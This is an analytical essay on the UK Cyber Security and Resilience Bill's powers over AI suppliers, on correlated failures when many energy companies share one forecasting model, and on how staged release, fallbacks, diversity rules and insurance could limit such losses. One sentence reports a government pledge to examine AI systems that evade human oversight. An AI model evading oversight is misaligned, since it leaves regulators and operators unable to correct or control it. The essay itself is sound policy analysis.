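The UK is considering a second tier for suppliers outside finance. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let 12 regulators designate "critical suppliers" in their sectors, according to ADS's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*. It would also extend existing security rules to data centres and about 1,000 IT service providers.

In October 2026 the government decided to strengthen what the Bill could do about AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the UK could not rely solely on AI developers to assess their own systems' risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to look at reporting rules for serious AI incidents and near misses, and at AI systems that evade human oversight. The government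 tabled an amendment on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Many of the practical duties remain undecided.

The clause could reach a long way up the supply chain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that if an energy company uses an AI model, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers. The government could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models. On this reading, an energy regulator could supervise the forecasting vendor and the developer of its underlying model, wherever they were based.

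Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers late, leaving Parliament little time to examine them. The UK also depends on American and Chinese models, and Smith cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. That figure predates the clause, so it does not measure the clause's effect. But if the new duties led developers to delay more releases, British companies would have fewer models and might become more dependent on those that remained.

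The forecasting case also doesn't fit the government's stated concerns well. When a model underestimates demand, nobody has lost control of it or attacked it. To cover it, secondary legislation would need to define an incident broadly enough to include harmful errors at many companies at once.

Another part of the Bill could cause a common-mode failure. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers want the power to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a vendor on national security grounds, and to bar them from discussing the order. If all forty electricity companies had to remove their forecasting model on the same day, they would switch to their fallbacks together, and secrecy could stop them from coordinating. Staggered deadlines would reduce this danger when the threat allowed time for them.

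*British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 16 November a House of Lords committee said the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needs. The committee asked ministers to widen the scope of regulation and give regulators enough resources. The number of regulators could also be a problem for shared models. Twelve regulators could each see a modest number of users in their own sector and conclude that a supplier was not critical, even though the total would have worried them. They would need to pool their registers to see that total.

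### Staged release and tested fallback

Suppose the vendor releases a new version that underestimates demand by 50 MW at every company. If all forty install it at once, the total bias is 2,000 MW. If four companies install it first, the total bias is 200 MW while the vendor looks for problems.

It is hard to notice. Ordinary errors vary by 100 MW from day to day, so one company would need 36 days of data before its average error was three standard deviations from zero. Adding data from the other three companies would help less than it seems, because they may share the same weather.

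A faster test is to run the old and new versions together on the same data. The weather affects both, so most of its effect cancels out when engineers compare them. If the difference between the two versions normally varies by 20 MW, a steady gap of 50 MW would exceed three standard deviations after two days. Engineers would then have reason to find the cause before the other thirty-six companies install the update, though the gap alone wouldn't show which version is right.

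Staged release does not help with an error that every version contains, or one that appears only in a cold winter. The rule would also have to cover new weather data and changed settings, since CrowdStrike's 2024 crash came from a type of file that the company did not release in stages.

Fallbacks can also fail together. If the model stops, the simplest replacement for each company's forecast is yesterday's demand. Suppose each of the forty companies has 2,000 MW of demand, and a heatwave begins overnight and raises it by 5%. Each company's forecast will be 100 MW too low, and the combined forecast will be 4,000 MW too low. The regulator could use past records to calculate the total error if every company had used its fallback on the same day. If that error was too large, some companies could instead use last week's demand adjusted for temperature, or a forecast from the grid operator.

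### Required diversity

A stricter rule would cap each vendor's share of the market. Suppose four models each serve ten of the companies, and companies that share a model make identical errors.

| Arrangement | One company's typical error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 100 MW | 4,000 MW |
| Four equally good models with independent errors | 100 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Four equally good models with a correlation of 0.5 | 100 MW | 3,160 MW |
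| The best model and three weaker ones with a correlation of 0.5 | 100 or 130 MW | 3,880 MW |

The experiment on forecasting questions found correlations well above 0.5 between leading models, so the second row is less attractive than it looks. In the last row, the total improves by only 3%, while the thirty companies that had to leave the best model get forecasts with 30% larger errors. If the weaker models had errors of 135 MW, the total would be back to about 4,000 MW.

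A better rule might be to have every company average the forecasts of several models. The total error would be the same as if the companies had divided the models among themselves, because each model would still have the same share of the total. But each company's own error would fall, to about 97 MW with the four models in the last row, slightly below the best single model's error. Each company would also have three other forecasts if one vendor failed. However, each company would need four contracts instead of one and would have to remove a failed model from the average quickly.

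Under either rule, the regulator should measure the overlap in errors directly instead of counting vendors.

### How insurers limit shared losses

Insurers have their own reason to count how many customers depend on the same infrastructure, because a single fault in it could lead many of them to claim at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

Suppose an insurer covers each of the forty companies for losses of up to €10 million, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The expected cost is €4 million a year, whether or not the failures are related. But European rules also require the insurer to be able to survive a year so bad that it occurs only once in 200 years. If claims are independent, the insurer would face three claims in such a year, or €30 million. If the model causes every claim, it would face all forty, or €400 million. An insurer that set its reserves by looking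 at each customer separately could go bankrupt.

Insurers may already carry much of this risk without having priced it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing policies often neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay for AI failures they never considered. The paper also reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of general-purpose models. That figure comes closer to measuring dependence than a count of models by country does, but it doesn't show how many of those deployments support infrastructure.

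Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track AI exposure across all their customers and model what would happen if a major provider failed. An insurer could then cap the total it would pay for failures of one model. With a limit of €100 million, it could cover ten of the forty companies in full, or all forty for €2.5 million each. It could also offer a lower price to companies with a tested fallback. Unlike a tier, a price can rise gradually as more customers depend on the same model.

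Contract wording can also determine who pays for correlated losses. Insurers buy their own cover from reinsurers, and some of it pays only when the losses from one event exceed a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is €50 million. If the faulty model counts as one event, the forty claims add up to €400 million and the reinsurer pays €350 million. If each company's loss counts as a separate event, none reaches €50 million and the insurer pays the full €400 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts specify when several losses count as one event.

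They also suggest excluding risks that insurers cannot yet cover, such as losses from the failure of an AI provider further up the supply chain. Some insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. An exclusion would give the forty companies a strong reason to keep a working fallback, because they would bear the loss themselves. But it would also remove their protection against the failure most likely to affect them all. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that exclusions leave businesses without cover when they most need it.

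Insurers could make a disaster worse by withdrawing together. Trout and colleagues compare this with the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. They argue that the largest AI risks will need government support. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in a larger market. However, the problem of simultaneous claims does not depend on his forecast of the market's size.

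Each insurer sees only its own customers, so if forty insurers each covered one of the electricity companies, none would notice that the companies shared a model. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, to track exposure across all its insurers. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) warns that insurers themselves come to depend on shared predictions and providers when they reuse the same AI models. If they all used one model to estimate accumulation risk, they could all underestimate it.

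### The case for sharing a model

All these measures could discourage companies from sharing a model, even though a shared model may well be safer than forty separate ones. If each company can spend €200,000 a year on testing, a vendor that serves all forty could spend up to €8 million a year testing one model. The vendor can also use what it learns from a storm at one company to improve forecasts for the others.

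Better accuracy can outweigh the higher correlation. Suppose this extra work halves the typical error to 50 MW. Forty identical errors then add up to 2,000 MW, less than the 2,250 MW from separate models whose 100 MW errors have a correlation of 0.3 because of the weather. Every company would also have a better forecast on ordinary days. The vendor would get credit for this improvement under a threshold in megawatts, but a rule based only on how many companies used the model would count it as a new danger.

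Another advantage of a shared model hosted by a vendor is that the vendor can fix a security flaw once for everyone. If each of the forty companies had to fix its own copy, and repair times varied randomly around an average of 30 days, the last would typically finish after about four months. Until then, attackers could use the flaw against the companies that hadn't fixed it. But an attacker who finds a flaw in the shared model before the vendor does can use it against all forty. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews arguments on both sides and finds no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

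Tiers that depend on market share are also hard to plan for. Suppose the tenth customer moves the vendor into a tier whose duties cost €2 million a year, while each customer pays €100,000. The vendor would need twenty more customers to cover the extra cost, so it might refuse the tenth. That would limit concentration but could also keep a small vendor with a better model from challenging a large one that had already paid for compliance.

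A regulator could soften this by increasing duties gradually and basing them on average exposure over several years. Advance notice, perhaps two years, would also give a vendor time to hire staff and adjust its prices before it entered the higher tier. But a popular AI product could gain hundreds of customers in that time. Some duties, such as staged release and joining the register, are cheap enough to apply from the first customer, so only the expensive ones would need to depend on market share.
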